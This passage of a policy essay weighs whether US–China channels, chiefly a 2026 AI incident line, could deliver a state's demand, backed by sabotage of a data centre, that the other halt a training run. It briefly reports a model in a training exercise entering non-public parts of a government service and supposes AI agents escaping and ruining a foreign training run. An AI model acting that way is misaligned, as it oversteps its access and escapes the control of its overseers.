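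## Could existing channels between Washington and Beijing carry such a demand?

A trusted official must read the draft demand aloud to a head of government. Washington and Beijing have several ways to arrange this, and in September 2026 they agreed to add the AI incident channel, a direct line for serious accidents involving AI. The official statements and press reports about these channels do not mention any threat to sabotage AI, so how the channels would handle one is conjecture.

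### The agreements of 2026

The two governments started with a narrower subject, a protocol to keep criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models. Their delegations discussed it when Trump visited Beijing in May, according to Lawder (2026), in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Beijing wanted to talk about guardrails because the United States was ahead in AI. That summer, Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted talks because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand, Asia Times (2026) reported. Either government would probably suspect the same motive behind a demand that it stop training.

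The incident channel came out of trade talks. On 20 September Bessent met China's vice premier, He Lifeng, in Manhattan and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent presented this as a means of communication and nothing like a treaty. The Americans kept the discussion away from chip export controls, the issue Beijing most wanted to reopen.

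Xi's state visit to Washington ended five days later with an agreement. The official Chinese text, published in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), provides for "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" and an AI dialogue, with the next exchange in November. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) calls the one-page Chinese statement light on details.

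The American and Chinese statements cover the same ground in different words, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents". "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's new name for all artificial intelligence. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese statement uses only "AI".

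Hendrycks and colleagues use "superintelligence" (SI) for AI far more capable than people. But if Washington demanded a stop to "SI training", a Chinese official might not know whether it meant every model in China or only one that could reach that level. An official who guessed wrong might shut down far too much or far too little.

### What the governments have not published

Bessent gave the fullest account of the channel in a speech in New York on 10 November. He wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and a direct channel to let either nation promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its models, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent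 Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). On that description, the channel is for each government to report accidents with its own models, so a demand to halt, which concerns somebody else's model, would fall outside its purpose.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour. Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump rejected global regulation of AI, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The day after the meeting, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should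 involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how that will work.

Neither Xinhua's account of the meeting nor the report of Bessent's remarks mentions the incident channel, the November exchange or the military memorandum. That doesn't prove that nothing happened. But *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the Chinese commerce ministry announced that the new Board of Trade had held its first meeting on 13 November, so Beijing evidently doesn't mind publicising such things. On 10 November Bessent was still describing the incident channel as something the governments had agreed to establish, and there is no public confirmation that it has opened since.

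Two days before the summit, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public materials also did not specify who would staff the channel, what counted as a reportable incident or what either side should do after an alert. Two older agreements gave more detail. In 2013 the United States and Russia set up a link for cyber incidents, in a statement archived online by The American Presidency Project. In 2015 the United States and China agreed on a cybercrime hotline, and emptywheel's *Obama and Xi Set Up a Red Cyberphone* (2015) reproduces the White House wording.

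| | US–Russia cyber link, 2013 | US–China cybercrime hotline, 2015 | US–China AI channel, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers? | Staff on duty day and night at the State Department and the Russian defence ministry | Not specified, but it served a group of senior police and intelligence officials | Not published |
| When should a government use it? | To inquire about a cybersecurity incident "of national concern" | When a problem arises over a request for help with malicious cyber activity | After a "serious" incident, with no published definition |
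| What happens next? | The staff put the inquiry to the other country's responsible authorities | The officials take up the problem at a higher level | Not published |

Geller, in *U.S. and China establish cyber working group with Cold War-esque 'hotline'*, describes who belonged to the 2015 group.

The word "serious" is open to interpretation. In June 2026, during an internal training exercise, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government statistics service. The company found no sign that the model had reached patients' records. If the service had been Chinese, one American official might have reported the episode within the hour, while another might have thought it too minor to mention.

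### Calls that nobody answered

A line between two governments is useful only if someone answers, and Chinese officials have several times declined to answer when the Americans were most anxious to talk.

Washington and Beijing set up a hotline between their presidents in 1998. In May 1999 American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. President Clinton tried to telephone Jiang Zemin, who did not take his call for about a week. In April 2001 an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter and made an emergency landing on the island of Hainan. The American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, spent hours trying to get a Chinese official to answer the phone.

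The defence ministries agreed on their own telephone link in November 2007 and first used it the following April. In September 2015 they added procedures for using it in a crisis. Kurt Campbell, Biden's chief adviser on Asia, complained in 2021 that when Americans used the hotline, it rang for hours in an empty room. On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, and Lloyd Austin, then defence secretary, asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart. Beijing refused, and its defence ministry said afterwards that the Americans had not created a proper atmosphere for a conversation.

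These failures probably had different causes. In 2023 Beijing was showing its displeasure, much as it did in August 2022, when it cancelled several sets of military talks after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. In 2001 Chinese officials may not have dared to say anything before their leaders settled on a position. Chinese analysts also raise a more principled objection, that a reliable hotline makes the Americans feel safe enough to keep sending spy planes near China's coast.

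Other calls did get through. General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, spoke to his Chinese counterpart, Li Zuocheng, in October 2020 and January 2021 to assure him that the United States was not about to attack. Successful calls attract less attention than failed ones, so the record may look worse than it is. But Milley was offering reassurance, and a call threatening a data centre would be made in circumstances much more like those of 2023.

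Delay is a serious problem for a threat with a deadline. The draft demand allows 17 days between the cooling failure and the deadline for stopping training, and a wait like Clinton's would use about 40 per cent of that. A written message avoids some of the delay because it can arrive even if nobody wants to discuss it. But neither government has said whether the AI channel will carry text, speech or both.

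All of these failures also involved American callers. There is much less evidence about how Washington would treat an urgent call from Beijing, so this record gives American senders more reason to worry than Chinese senders.

### Choosing a carrier

The incident channel is one of the possible ways to deliver the demand. The ratings below are judgments, and those for the incident channel are mostly guesses.

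| Carrier | Can it speak with authority? | Does it have technical staff? | Does it leave a record? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI incident channel | Unknown | Unknown, though it would be odd without any | Probably, and certainly if it carries text |
| AI dialogue | Fairly well, if the officials have instructions | Probably | Yes, in both governments' minutes |
| Leaders' meeting | Better than any other | Seldom in the room | Yes, in interpreters' and aides' notes |
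| Military lines | Yes, on military matters | Few people who know how AI companies train models | Yes, on both sides |
| Intelligence services | Yes, if the director delivers the message | Yes, especially on intrusions | Yes, but in closely held files |
| Unofficial expert talks | No | Better than any other | Often a public statement |

If a leader delivered the demand personally, the other side would not doubt that it was authorized. Trump and Xi met in May, September and November 2026 and expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December, which is unusually often. But more than four months passed between the Beijing and Washington summits, long enough for a 90-day training run to have started and finished. Leaders can also be indiscreet. Trump told reporters about his conversation with Xi on cyberattacks before his plane had landed. The arrangement also depends heavily on the two men. In Shenzhen,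 Trump told Xi that as long as they were in charge "we are never going to have a problem", an assurance that doesn't cover their successors. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, told the Associated Press that the working-level talks and crisis mechanisms looked like an attempt to make the stability more durable.

An envoy such as Bessent could deliver the demand between summits. Beijing would take him seriously because he has access to Trump and a regular counterpart in He Lifeng. But Bessent and He Lifeng mostly bargain about tariffs, and He Lifeng might well treat a threat against a training run as another opening position in trade talks. Bessent has also said that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. If he then told Beijing to stop training for everyone's safety, Chinese officials could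 quote that remark in reply.

The dialogue should suit the details of a demand better than the threat itself. People who know how to test models can argue about what counts as training, which a head of government can't do. But a threat made in a meeting with many participants could leak. About a dozen Americans heard the Chinese hint about Taiwan in Geneva in 2024, and a newspaper reported it within four months. The dialogue also needs a date, and the governments had not announced one for the November exchange by the eve of the Shenzhen summit.

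Military lines reach people who can order an attack, but they are poorly suited to explaining a limited one. If a defence minister called about a broken cooling system, his counterpart might wonder whether more attacks were coming, and Chinese officers might put their forces on alert before anyone had established that the call concerned a single building. The planned memorandum could make the lines more reliable, although Austin's call went unanswered despite the crisis procedures of 2015.

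Intelligence services have kept talking when other contacts failed. In May 2023 William Burns, then CIA director, secretly travelled to China and met intelligence officials. That same month Beijing turned down a meeting between the two countries' defence ministers. An intelligence chief would also know how the sender had got into the data centre and could decide on the spot how much to reveal. Journalists learned of Burns's trip within weeks, but not everything he had said. If the sender wants a private conversation with someone who has authority, an intelligence channel is probably the best existing route, at least until the target asks a hard question about computing limits.

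Unofficial talks bring together scientists and former officials who can speak freely because they don't represent anyone. The participants could not deliver a believable ultimatum, and any scientist who tried would probably be denied another visa. But they can agree on terms that governments later adopt. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Beijing proposed that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. The behavior they wanted to prohibit is quite close to the intelligence recursion that Hendrycks and colleagues want to deter, and a demand using wording that Chinese scientists had already signed might be easier to understand.

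### Should a safety line carry a threat?

There is still a reasonable case for using the incident channel, which should have several advantages that Seaborn lacked in Hanoi. It should be quick, since a government that learns of a runaway model can't wait for the next summit. Its staff should know what a saved copy of a model is and be able to find whoever runs the data centre. If the dialogue goes well, the two sides will also have agreed on what some technical terms mean.

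All of that depends on details nobody has announced, including who would answer the line. A diplomat on the night shift would get the message quickly but not understand it. An engineer would have no authority to make decisions and might tell a dozen colleagues while trying to find out what the message means. The two countries also have no shared vocabulary yet. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article described by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that they lack common criteria for when to send an alert and a common understanding of how to respond, which he thinks could lead one side to mistake a technical event for an attack.

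In October 2016 the Obama administration used a safety line, the cyber link set up in 2013, to warn Moscow about election hacking, and the nuclear risk centres that run the link kept working afterwards. This is mildly encouraging, though the warning was much gentler than the draft demand. Washington and Moscow also needed those centres for thousands of routine notifications a year under arms control agreements. The AI channel has no publicly announced routine traffic, so a government that felt insulted could stop answering with little practical effect until the next accident.

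Suppose, for illustration, that a halt is worth 100 to the sender, and that using the incident channel instead of an envoy would raise the chance of a halt from 30 to 35 per cent. The sender gains 5 on average. Suppose also that a working channel is worth 40 because it helps contain accidents, and that there is an even chance the target then abandons it. The sender loses 20 on average, so it would do better to send the envoy. A sender that valued the halt at 1,000, because it believed the model might kill everyone, would gain 50 and lose 20, so it might reasonably use the channel. But it would also have to believe that the channel was more persuasive than an envoy, and there is no evidence for that yet.

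Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, thinks cooperation might begin with small exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, but warns that distrust could hinder it. An alert about an accident reveals something about the reporting country's models and how well it controls them. Officials who had received a threat over the same channel would have good reason to report less, since anything they disclosed might help a future saboteur.

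Accidents that cross a border would cause the worst confusion. If an American company's AI agents escaped, got into a Chinese data centre and ruined a training run, Washington ought to report it at once. It would have to tell Beijing, in effect, that an American system had wrecked the run, that nobody had intended it, and that it might happen again. The same message would also serve a saboteur who wanted to claim responsibility without admitting sabotage, because it identifies the sender, shows inside knowledge and hints at further damage, while still letting the sender call it an accident.

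A coercer might want to disguise a threat as an accident report, but such a report contains no demand, and adding one would reveal the threat. When a government reports a real accident, a frightened recipient could read a demand into the message and start deciding how to retaliate. Chinese officials might give an American accident report the benefit of the doubt if they had never received a threat over the channel, but they would be foolish to do so after even one.
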